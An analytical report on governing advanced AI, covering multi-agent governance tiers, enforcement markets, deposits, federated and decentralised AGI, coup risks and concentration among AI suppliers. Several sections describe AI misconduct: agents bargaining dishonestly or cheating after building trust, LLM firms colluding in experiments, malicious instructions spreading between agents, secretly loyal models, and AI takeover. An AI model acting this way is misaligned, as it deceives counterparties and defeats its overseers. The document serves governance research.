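The clearest official step towards joint development is the European Future AI Initiative, announced on 2 December in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission will pool public computing power and private investment to create one laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027.

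The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models and make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. This is much closer to joint development than a declaration about testing is, but it isn't yet joint control of an AGI. Pooling money and computers doesn't by itself give each country a vote on what a model may do or a way to shut it down.

The laboratory's initial funding is also modest. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, roughly a thousand times as much. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership of middle-ranking "bridge powers" could produce frontier models. But by the paper's own figures, all the countries other than the US and China together have about 10% of the world's AI computing power.

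A European project could matter even if it didn't catch up. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance, among the threats that could persuade the US to share control. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised they didn't have the technology.

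## Can common rules govern AIs that belong to many owners?

In a federated design, countries or companies can each keep their own AIs, rather than owning one together, and agree on rules for how those AIs interact. Aviation already works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but as Reid and colleagues point out, it is routine because both sides follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

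Shared rules work only if somebody can identify and penalise whoever breaks them. An organisation that owns every agent can do both by itself. Organisations that share an agreement need one another's help, and organisations without an agreement may not even know who they are dealing with.

### One insurance claim, three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by the minimum governance that any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, each organisation controls its own agents and accepts a common framework. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no central authority sets the rules.

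Suppose a driver claims £3,000 for a damaged car, and the insurer owns every agent that handles the claim. One agent sorts the claim, another checks the policy, a third estimates the cost of repairs and a fourth pays. The insurer can make them pass information in a fixed form, with spaces for the policy number, date and amount, so that an agent detects missing details. It can also test all four together and stop them if the payments look wrong.

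Now suppose a garage's agent makes the estimate and a hire firm's agent arranges a replacement car, under an agreement all three firms have signed. The insurer can no longer read or change the instructions the garage gave its agent. The garage and the hire firm have the same problem with the insurer's agents. If one of those agents wrongly rejects an estimate, the garage can't inspect it to find out why.

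In the open version, the driver's personal agent submits the claim with an invoice from a garage that has not signed anything. The insurer may not know who owns the garage's agent, or whether the garage exists.

| What the insurer may want to do | It owns every agent | The firms share an agreement | A stranger's agent is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what an agent may do | Yes, for every agent | Only for its own, within the agreement | Only for its own |
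| Know who owns an agent | Always | Yes, if the firms share a register | Perhaps not |
| Find out which agent made a mistake | Usually, from its own records | Only if the firms can combine their records | Often impossible |
| Test all the agents together | Yes | Only with the other firms' help | No |
| Reverse a mistaken decision | Yes, until it pays | Needs the other firm's consent or a ruling | There may be nobody to ask |
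| Shut an agent down | Any of them | Its own, though the agreement may let somebody suspend the others | Only its own |

An insurer's claims system can move into a harder tier without any change to its software. If the insurer built the system for human customers and one of them starts using an AI agent, the system now includes an agent that the insurer doesn't control. Reid and colleagues assume that Allianz's customers have accepted its terms, so they put its Nemo agents, which handle simple claims, in the federated tier. If customers couldn't be relied on to keep to those terms, the same system would belong in the open tier.

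An insurer in the open tier has two main options. It can give its agent very narrow powers, such as collecting documents and paying claims of up to £500, but a person would have to handle the £3,000 claim. Or it can deal only with agents that voluntarily follow public standards for proving their identity. Those standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents across the internet. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free certificates automatically.

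### What goes wrong under a shared agreement

Reid and colleagues describe twelve failures in the federated tier. Seven arise between the agents:

- Two firms give the same word different meanings. If "authorised" means "start work" to the garage and "ready for review" to the insurer, the garage may repair a car that the insurer won't pay for.
- Malicious instructions spread from one firm's agents to another's.
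- An agent bargains dishonestly. It might report repairs that it hasn't finished, or behave well on many small claims and then cheat on a large one.
- Agents use up something they share, such as a daily allowance of searches in a database.
- Agents collude, for example on prices.
- An outsider persuades an agent to do business outside the agreed channels, where the rules don't apply.
- Many agents react to the same signal at once. If one insurer cuts its prices slightly, a million customers' agents might switch to it on the same day, then leave together when it raises them again.

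The other five concern how to govern the agents. Firms may be unable to combine their records to find the cause of a mistake. An agent may agree to a deal that its owner didn't authorise, or pass private data to a firm that never promised to protect it. A harmful pattern may span all the firms without any of them seeing the whole of it, and no firm can test the whole system by itself.

Many of these failures would be easy to fix inside one organisation. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal for more than $10,000. If both agents had the same owner, a manager could cancel the order. Because they have different owners, the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer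 has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A good agreement would require both agents to confirm the terms before committing and give their owners a cooling-off period.

The study leaves two large problems open at this tier. The first is that companies that supply agents may adopt incompatible standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them compatible. The second is that members need somewhere to test their agents against one another over long periods. Dishonest bargaining appears only when owners have interests that actually differ, so a firm that simulated all the owners itself would probably miss it. But rivals may not want to reveal their best strategies in a test, so a realistic test is hard to arrange.

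### Why a written ban isn't enough

An agreement can forbid all these failures, but agents may ignore a rule that costs them money. In a second paper titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models play rival firms that chose how much of several products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them. Without any rules, they colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

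In another 90 runs, a public rulebook set out penalties and ways to return to good standing, and software applied them when the market's results showed evidence of collusion. The software never rewrote a firm's decisions. Severe collusion fell to 5 of the 90 runs (5.6%).

This supports the argument by Pierucci and colleagues, in the companion theoretical paper, that designers should create conditions in which obeying the rules is an agent's best strategy. It also partly answers Reid and colleagues' worry that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an AI as it might deter an employee. A penalty can still influence an AI that is trying to make a profit, or lead its owner to give it better instructions.

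However, each market had only two firms, and the researchers ran the enforcement honestly. A real market could have thousands of firms, some with good reason to bribe whoever applied the penalties.

### A market designed for safety

Tomašev and colleagues propose a much larger system of enforcement for patchwork AGI, though most of its safeguards would also suit ordinary agents. Agents would have to join a controlled market before they could trade. The market would be separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check important actions before they took effect outside it.

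Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identifier that others couldn't forge. A central directory would link each identifier to the agent's legal owner. Otherwise, an owner could abandon an agent with a bad reputation and return with a new one. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one owner for every 88 agents.

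Agents with lasting identities can build lasting reputations. The insurer could see how the garage's agent had treated other firms, and others in the market could quickly exclude an agent that broke their trust. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when an agent is new or faces an unusually large temptation, so agents would also have to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had been malicious or careless, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

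Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others, much as a factory pays a pollution tax. Suppose the insurers share a database of repair prices, and one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries. Each copy is worth 1p to that agent but costs the other users 2p by making searches slower and less accurate. A 2p fee per copy would make the copying unprofitable. The right fee is hard to know, however. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful, and that the market would need a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

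Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerously fast or unstable. A mild response might raise the cost of each transaction for the fastest agents. The strongest would pause everything except essential work until people understood the problem. Pauses also cause harm. For example, if the market for insurance claims stopped for a week, drivers would wait a week longer for their cars.

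To prevent a takeover, the market would limit the share of computing power or influence that any agent, owner or group could accumulate, perhaps by taxing or capping large holdings. This safeguard depends heavily on the directory, because an owner who could register 100 agents under false names could stay below any limit.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law for their approach to liability. A firm can be held responsible without anyone deciding which employee was at fault, and a group of agents could likewise count as one legal body. If the garage, the hire firm and the insurer formed such a body to handle claims, a driver could sue it without working out whose agent made the mistake. Agents might also need insurance to enter the market. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect agents, since they would charge more for risky ones and refuse to cover the worst.

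Safety checks cost money, which can drive careful agents out of the market. If a careful agent charges £12 for an estimate and a careless one charges £10, customers who can't tell them apart will choose the careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. They acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed.

### When does a deposit deter cheating?

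Suppose the garage's agent can add £300 to an estimate for work that the car doesn't need. If the overseer catches it, the agent returns the £300 and loses its deposit. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the gain is *G* and the deposit is *D*, cheating brings in (1 − *p*)*G* on average and costs *pD*. The deposit therefore deters cheating only if it is larger than *G*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

| Chance of catching a false estimate | Deposit needed to deter a £300 fraud |
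|---|---|
| 50% | More than £300 |
| 20% | More than £1,200 |
| 5% | More than £5,700 |
| 1% | More than £29,700 |

At a 20% chance of getting caught, a £2,000 deposit is enough. The agent gains £240 on average by cheating and loses £400.

But the same £2,000 deposit won't deter cheating if it covers many claims at once. Suppose the agent inflates 100 estimates and collects the money before the overseer checks any of them. The overseer catches about 20, so the agent keeps £24,000 from the other 80 and loses only £2,000. If it had put down £2,000 for each claim, it would have lost £40,000 on the 20 that were caught. Deposits therefore have to grow with the amount of work an agent has under way.

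A larger deposit also hurts honest agents if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 20% of false estimates but also wrongly condemns 1% of honest ones. The deposit must now be more than about £1,260, because honesty no longer guarantees that the agent will get it back. This costs honest agents an average of £12.60 per claim. If the garage earns only £10 per claim, any deposit large enough to stop cheating will drive honest garages out of the market. A better overseer could solve this by catching half of the false estimates while still wrongly condemning only 1% of honest ones. A deposit of just over £306 would then be enough, at a cost of about £3 per honest claim.

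A valuable reputation works like an extra deposit. If exclusion from the market would cost the garage £5,000 in future profits, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a £300 fraud without any deposit. But it wouldn't deter a £50,000 fraud, so an agent might behave well for years while it waits for a large claim.

A deposit of this kind deters only agents that care about money. It would also do very little about irreversible harm, since the risk of losing £2,000 wouldn't stop somebody who wants to start an epidemic. For work that could cause a catastrophe, the market would have to refuse permission in advance.

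### Is a market easier to govern than a single AGI?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators would mostly control visible transactions, so they would rely less on working out an opaque AI's goals. People have long regulated companies this way. A tax inspector, for example, can check a company's accounts without knowing whether its directors are good people. A market can also suspend one bad agent while the others carry on, whereas shutting down a single AGI would stop everything that relied on it.

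However, the plan still requires each agent to be aligned individually, because market rules alone might not restrain a capable agent with bad goals. Transactions are also visible only inside the market, and an owner who found the rules too expensive could trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want countries to agree on common standards, so that no country becomes a place to avoid the rules.

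The more serious difficulty is that the market needs a central authority to keep the directory, judge who loses a deposit, stop trading and decide who has too much power. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this takes some centralised enforcement, and that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture it. If a million agents had each deposited £2,000, whoever captured the authority would control £2 billion. They could also erase a rival's identity, seize its deposit or stop trading just as the rival was about to win a contract.

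The centre might still be much less dangerous than an AGI if its work took very little intelligence, such as keeping a list of names. Judging is harder, because an overseer may need to be nearly as capable as an agent to tell whether the agent's bridge design was careless. If one AI model judged every dispute, the market would contain a single AI with power over everybody, which a federated design is supposed to avoid.

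So the claim is plausible only if enforcement stays simple or the members divide it up. Suppose five judges rule on each deposit, a majority decides, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each judge. The attacker then has about a 0.9% chance of controlling the verdict, compared with 10% if there were a single judge. But if all five are copies of the same model, whatever corrupts one will probably corrupt the rest.

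*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing the work by type, as many constitutions do. One set of institutions would write the rules for a task, another would carry it out and a third would judge the result. No agent could then set its own rules and approve its own work. The plan also includes deposits and taxes on agents that become too dominant.

This is a sensible way to stop agents marking their own work, but it may not prevent capture. All three branches would rely on a blockchain from Ruan's own organisation, the NetX Foundation, which has its own digital token and so stands to gain if the plan succeeds. If people could buy votes in the system's governing bodies, one rich buyer might capture all three branches. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined cross-border payment, which explains how it would work but doesn't test it. Ruan also accepts that more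 work is needed on when participants would regard the system's rulings as legitimate.

Members of a group can sometimes enforce rules on one another without a powerful ruler. Reid and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities preserve shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. In Valencia, for example, farmers have for centuries elected judges from among themselves to settle disputes over irrigation water. Rules like these may be harder to enforce among AI owners, who may not know one another as the farmers do and could copy a shared model and leave.

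### What if a member copies the system and leaves?

An AI can be copied, which is a serious problem for any shared system that tries to make its members follow common rules. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel nevertheless argues that an open, decentralised AGI is the safest kind. He has a stake in this view because his team is building Hyperon, a system designed to run across many owners' computers with no central controller.

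Goertzel expects that AGI won't need the huge data centres that today's leading companies use. If it can run on ordinary, scattered machines, governments will have no obvious place to inspect or switch off, and they will be unable to enforce a verified pause in AI development. The realistic choice would then be how to distribute AGI. Goertzel prefers a network whose reasoning outsiders can inspect and whose participants govern it together. He argues that a network's goals would blend those of its participants, whereas a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own dominance.

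He doesn't claim that decentralisation is always safe. In his view, its safety depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

- whether AGI needs giant computers
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves itself
- whether a copy can work alone
- whether the whole network stays ahead of any copy
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
- whether the people in charge are both well-meaning and competent.

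Goertzel's expectation about hardware is so far the weakest part of the case that decentralisation is unavoidable. The strongest models of late 2026 come from companies with enormous computing power, and Hyperon hasn't yet produced an AGI. If AGI needs giant data centres, governments can inspect them, and much of the case fails.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel worries that somebody could clone part of the network and retrain it to replace its beneficial goals with selfish or harmful ones. He argues that a copy cut off from the network should be much weaker, because it would lose the shared knowledge, the other agents and the reputations that made the network so capable. He also proposes a technical way to make the most dangerous abilities hard to take out of the network, but accepts that a young network wouldn't yet have the full protection and that authorised members could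 still misuse those abilities.

If copies are weaker, common rules also become easier to enforce. Suppose a member earns £1 million a year inside the network and could earn £900,000 by leaving with a copy. It will accept rules that cost it up to £100,000 a year. If the copy would earn only £200,000, the member will accept rules that cost it up to £800,000.

But this works only against members who want what the network offers. Goertzel acknowledges that a terrorist group might be able to design a devastating biological weapon with a system a tenth as intelligent as the whole network. The network's greater intelligence would then help little, because its defenders couldn't recall the pathogen. He replies that secrecy offers no robust protection either, since spies can steal a company's AI. That is a fair point about the long run, but even a delay of a year or two could give governments time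 to prepare vaccines and screen orders for DNA.

Goertzel also concedes that a state with enough resources might reproduce the network's advantages outside it, and that members with the largest stakes could take control of its governance. If votes depended on stake, anyone who bought 51% could outvote everybody else. Goertzel would also base votes on reputation, encourage wide participation and set constitutional limits on what the majority may do, though he calls this a design goal and not a guarantee. Votes based on reputation bring back the problem of false identities, because one owner could run thousands of agents that praise one another, so even a network with no central owner would need a trustworthy way to check who its voters are.

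## Who gains power under each design?

An AI gives power to whoever can tell it what to do. Other people can limit that power if they can switch the AI off or refuse to cooperate. In a network like Goertzel's, thousands of people might each hold a small share of these powers, while a company or government that ran the only advanced AI might hold nearly all of them.

The United States may face this choice first. Several American companies are trying to build AGI, and the government could merge them or leave them to compete.

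### One western project or several?

Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024, revised March 2025) considers what would happen if western countries merged their AGI projects. Forethought says nobody should be very confident that merging would be good, and tentatively thinks it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

Merging would reduce one kind of racing. A company that wants to test a model for three months will hesitate if a western rival is two months behind, and a merged project wouldn't have that rival. But a government could also reduce racing by requiring every company to run the same tests. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it gives companies a reason to look for flaws in one another's models and to publish safety research so that they look responsible. They may also make safer products, if customers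 can tell the difference.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the US down by blockading Taiwan. The merged US project might also be slower than expected, with more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger to the public as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a long lead.

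Merging projects could also make security better or worse. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a much more valuable target, and espionage against it might start sooner. Forethought expects merging to do more to protect model weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to steal them.

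Merging AI projects into one would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project wouldn't need to sell its best models to stay ahead of competitors, so everyone else might have access only to weaker ones. It would also probably become closer to the government, since a president can monitor one project much more closely than five.

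The government could try to prevent this by requiring the project to license its models to competing companies, or by banning it from political lobbying, but a later government could drop those rules. Companies that must sell their models to survive have a more dependable reason to keep selling them. Forethought hasn't seen a convincing plan for stopping a merged project from ignoring the limits on it once it had become hugely powerful.

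### The case for merging

The main argument on the other side is that the least careful project can endanger everyone. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Once a model that can help make biological weapons is public, the other four companies' caution doesn't help.

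Regulation could solve part of this problem without a merger. Forethought suggests that several companies could keep competing but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would replace five separate decisions with one. But the regulator would have to understand models that only the companies had studied closely, and Forethought accepts that good regulation might be very unlikely.

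Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. If merging cut that risk by a fifth but added four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, someone who puts the takeover risk at 10% should oppose it, because it would make them only two points safer from takeover. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would gain ten points and should support merging. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and they doubt that merging would reduce it much.

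Some people favour planning for a merger because they think one is inevitable, as training runs may become so expensive that only one project can afford them. Forethought replies that high costs alone don't lead to a monopoly. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and brought in $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit, although three couldn't. Governments can also contract with several companies, as they already do in defence.

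One project could still pull so far ahead that no other matters. To keep rivals from falling too far behind, Forethought suggests making the leader sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. The government would have to impose this rule before the leader became powerful enough to defy it.

Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project with strong outside checks could be safer than a badly regulated race, but a secretive one could be more dangerous than well-regulated competition. Both of the safer options need a competent US government, and a government that can't regulate five companies well probably can't be trusted to run one project well either.

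### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought reached its verdict because it fears that a small group could use AI to seize a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators have always relied on other people. When hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

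Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make such refusals matter less.

A president could gain power by replacing soldiers and officials with AIs that obey the president above the law. This needn't involve deception, since most organisations already expect staff to follow the person at the top. It would be easiest under a centralised design, because the president would have to change the instructions of only one system. A distributed design wouldn't prevent it if the army bought all its AI from one company, because other companies' AIs couldn't refuse orders given to the army's AI. Under a federated design, other members could stop a jointly controlled AI from taking part in a coup. But if each government kept control of its own army's AI, the federation wouldn't prevent a coup at home.

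The second route is hidden loyalty. Someone could train an AI to behave normally for everybody while secretly serving one person. The culprit might be an executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy, and the AI could pass the loyalty on if it helped to train its successors. Under a centralised design, one corrupted model could end up in every ministry, with few outside experts able to detect it. Under a distributed design, the culprit would have to corrupt several developers' models, unless everyone had built on the same one. A federated design has an advantage because members that distrust one another can each send inspectors to watch the training. Still, the inspectors might all miss the same thing, especially if they relied on similar AIs.

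The third route is exclusive access, in which a small group might have an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Competition is a good defence. If companies have to sell their best models, courts, journalists and opposition parties can use them too. But competition doesn't close the gap completely, since companies use new models internally before they sell them. A federation could close it by giving every member access to a new model on the day the project's own staff got it, rather than waiting for a vote on public release, which might come months too late.

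One route can also lead to another. A group with exclusive access could use its AI to make the next model secretly loyal to the group, then sell that model to the army.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for coups before AI is powerful enough to carry one out. They also recommend enforcing these rules with technical safeguards and independent oversight. An AI that refused to help with a coup could help stop it, as the KGB unit's refusal did in 1991. None of the three designs guarantees that an army's AI would refuse. An army could buy law-abiding AI from a monopoly, or blindly obedient AI from a competitive market.

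### Many owners, few suppliers

A distributed design can still concentrate power if all the agents' owners depend on the same supplier. A law firm's agent might need chips, a cloud company that rents them out, a base model, and an orchestrator that sends it work. A supplier at any of these layers could gain power over thousands of agents it doesn't own.

Nvidia, the leading supplier among chip designers, can influence who gets scarce chips, but its largest customers also have some power over it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's disclosures up to January 2026 show that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, so losing one would hurt it badly. Google has partly escaped dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in AI computing power at the end of 2025, when it held more than any other company, to these chips. However,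 Google still relies on outside factories to make them.

Cloud computing is quite concentrated, and the trend is upwards. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American firms, as Epoch AI found. (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put China's share at 15%, so these counts are clearly uncertain.)

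The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic relies mostly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) probably used less than half. So the use of AI chips was less concentrated than their ownership, although Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their shares in 2026.

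These figures are only a rough guide to concentration in base models, because a company can use a lot of computing power without having many customers. But they show how few organisations can train the most capable models. If a developer made its model slightly more favourable to one political party, thousands of agents might change their advice on the same day without their owners noticing. Such a subtle change could be more dangerous than withdrawing the model, which would cause an obvious crisis and lead customers to look for a replacement.

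Orchestrators are newer, and nobody seems to have measured their market shares. But if one orchestrator handled 80% of requests for legal work and stopped sending any to a particular firm's agent, the firm would lose most of its potential customers, even though it could still own and run the agent.

| Layer | Recent figure | What a dominant supplier could do | How quickly it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
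| Chips | Four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (2024 to January 2026) | Refuse to sell new chips | Slowly, because old chips keep working |
| Cloud computing | Five companies owned 71% of AI computing power (end of 2025) | Cut off a customer's machines | At once |
| Base model | Five leading developers probably used less than half of AI computing power (end of 2025) | Withdraw the model or change its behaviour | At once, perhaps without anyone noticing |
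| Orchestrator | No reliable figure | Send work to favoured agents | Within days |

A supplier's power also depends on how long its customers would need to replace it. A law firm might change orchestrators in a week and base models in a month. If its cloud company cut it off, it could move to another with spare chips. But building a rival to the leading chip designer could take many years, so chip designers may have the most lasting power, even though cloud companies can act faster. Contracts and competition law limit what all these suppliers can do, as long as a government is willing and able to enforce them.

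### Who controls Anthropic?

Power can also be concentrated inside a supplier. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how a company can have millions of owners but very few people in control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake? | Power |
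|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | At most 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | No vote, except where the law requires one |
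| E | Employees | No | Votes on certain protections |

Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, in a sale that closed on 20 November. Even if all these investors voted together, they couldn't outvote the founders' single Class F share.

The founders can keep this power while owning little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's own charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg says is about 5% of the company, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in all, and the seven founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that they would have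 only a limited voice without the special share.

A majority of the founders, or four of the seven, can decide how to cast the special share's votes. Without a majority, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the result. This may rarely happen, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority unless somebody abstains. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two people could apparently control most of the votes.

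The trust is the main check on the founders. It elects most of the directors, while the founders' votes normally decide who fills the other seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as though they were shares of one vote. The trust can't run the company or set its strategy. The directors supervise the managers, and the managers and their staff decide how to train Claude and who may use it.

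This chain could be slow in an emergency. Suppose Anthropic's executives wanted to sell a version of Claude without its usual limits, and the trustees objected. The trustees couldn't cancel the sale. They could replace directors, who could then replace the executives, but this might take weeks, and a customer could copy or misuse the model much sooner. A shareholder vote also wouldn't reveal that an engineer had given Claude a hidden loyalty. Ownership rules can determine who is entitled to give orders, but the company also needs technical controls to stop anyone else from giving them.

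Employees have some formal power too. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to let employees' shares break ties on some issues. Their informal power is probably greater, because Anthropic can't build or run Claude without them. That power will shrink as AI takes over more of their work, which is the change that worries Davidson and colleagues.

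Unlike the founders, Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, but their data centres provide most of Anthropic's computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, about four and a half times what investors paid in the share sale. A cloud company with almost no votes may therefore have more influence over what Anthropic can do than a pension fund with millions of voting shares. But the suppliers also depend on Anthropic, and would lose a huge customer if they cut it off.

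Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Supporters argue that founder control allows spending on safety or long-term research without fear of a shareholder revolt. Anthropic's trust makes power less concentrated than it would be if a single founder controlled both the vote and the board. But people who use Claude, or whose jobs it affects, have no formal say at any stage.

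### Do open weights spread power?

If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't withdraw or secretly change the copies people already have. How far this spreads power depends on who has chips, because people need them to run the model and need a great many to train a better one.

*All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026) compares today's AI with the giant computers of the 1960s, which many people saw as tools of big companies and the military. A group of hobbyists in California thought small, cheap computers could give power to ordinary people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak doesn't expect AI to follow the same path by default. More computing power, data and electricity make AI more capable, so the leading systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

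Barak worries that the few organisations able to afford these systems could capture most of their economic value, or that people could hand control to the AIs themselves. He also notes that the US is falling behind in open-weight models and that closed models face growing restrictions. But he thinks laws and institutions can still spread power even if scaling continues. In his view, no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and people who concentrate power now in the hope of sharing it later may never get the chance.

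That last point is a good reply to anyone who wants to put one trustworthy project in charge temporarily. Barak is less specific about how to spread power while computing remains scarce. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but argues that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to justify taking away too much freedom. The warning is fair, but a biological weapon could kill far more people than a spy could, so the right balance may be different for the most dangerous abilities.

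Open weights spread some kinds of power much better than others. Say a hospital group has 100 chips and a technology company has a million, and both run the same open model. The hospital's copies are as capable as the company's, but the company can run 10,000 times as many. The hospital's 100 chips may be plenty for help with diagnoses, but if the two are racing to find a flaw in the same software, the company will almost certainly win.

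The falling cost of AI has a similar effect. Each year, far more people can afford a given ability, but the richest developers will also have better models, so they could stay just as far ahead of everyone else. That lead matters more to people who want to resist a coup than to people who want an AI doctor, because resisting a coup depends on how good the other side's AI is as well as their own.

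Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. A hospital that rents a closed model has to accept new terms or rebuild its system around another model, while one with an open model can take the same weights to a different cloud company. This weakens the power of base-model developers and makes cloud companies compete, but it doesn't reduce the power of chip suppliers.

The developer keeps some power even after it publishes a model, because it decides whether to publish the next one. A country that relies on the leading Chinese open-weight models may be left with outdated models if their developers stop publishing. A hidden loyalty in a model could also spread to everyone who downloads the weights. Outsiders would be more likely to find it than in a closed model, since they can study the weights directly, but nobody could then recall every copy.

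Overall, open weights seem better at helping people resist pressure from developers and governments than at helping them compete. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it to treat patients if the developer raises its prices or a government tells the developer to cut the hospital off. But a terrorist group with the same weights can also defy developers and governments, and nobody can switch off its copy.

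### What do ordinary people gain from a federation?

In a federation, the members with decisive votes and whoever administers the shared rules tend to gain the most power. The members are usually governments or companies. Even if ten governments shared an AI fairly, each could use it to watch its own citizens, who might have no way to object.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems now act as centres of power in their own right, and that law should treat them as a fourth kind of social actor alongside people, the state and businesses. It considers economic, physical and official power, as well as power over what people know and over the stories they tell about the world. It proposes a federal system in which each of the four actors, including ordinary people, can check the others, much as courts and legislatures check each other.

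Treating an AI as an actor helps to reveal influence that counting only chips and votes would miss. A company with 5% of the world's computing power could still have enormous influence if its model wrote half of the news. But treating an AI as an actor could also help its owner avoid blame. If a benefits agency's AI wrongly rejects a claim, the agency shouldn't be able to blame the AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that they are describing what AI systems do, not claiming that the systems are persons. They also assume a liberal democracy with working courts, so their checks might not protect people in a federation's more authoritarian members.

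### Who can command, refuse and shut down?

The table below assumes that the AI obeys the people with authority over it. If it is misaligned or has a hidden loyalty, those people may not have these powers in practice.

| Design | Who can command the AI? | Who can refuse? | Who can shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, under one company | Its managers, under a board that founders or investors choose | Staff, while the company still needs them, and the government through law | The company, its government or its cloud supplier |
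| Centralised, under one government | The head of government and the project's leaders | Officials, courts and safety boards, if they are independent | The same government |
| Distributed, with rented models | Each owner, within the developer's limits | Any owner, and any supplier that the owner depends on | Each owner for its own agents, and a developer or cloud company for thousands at once |
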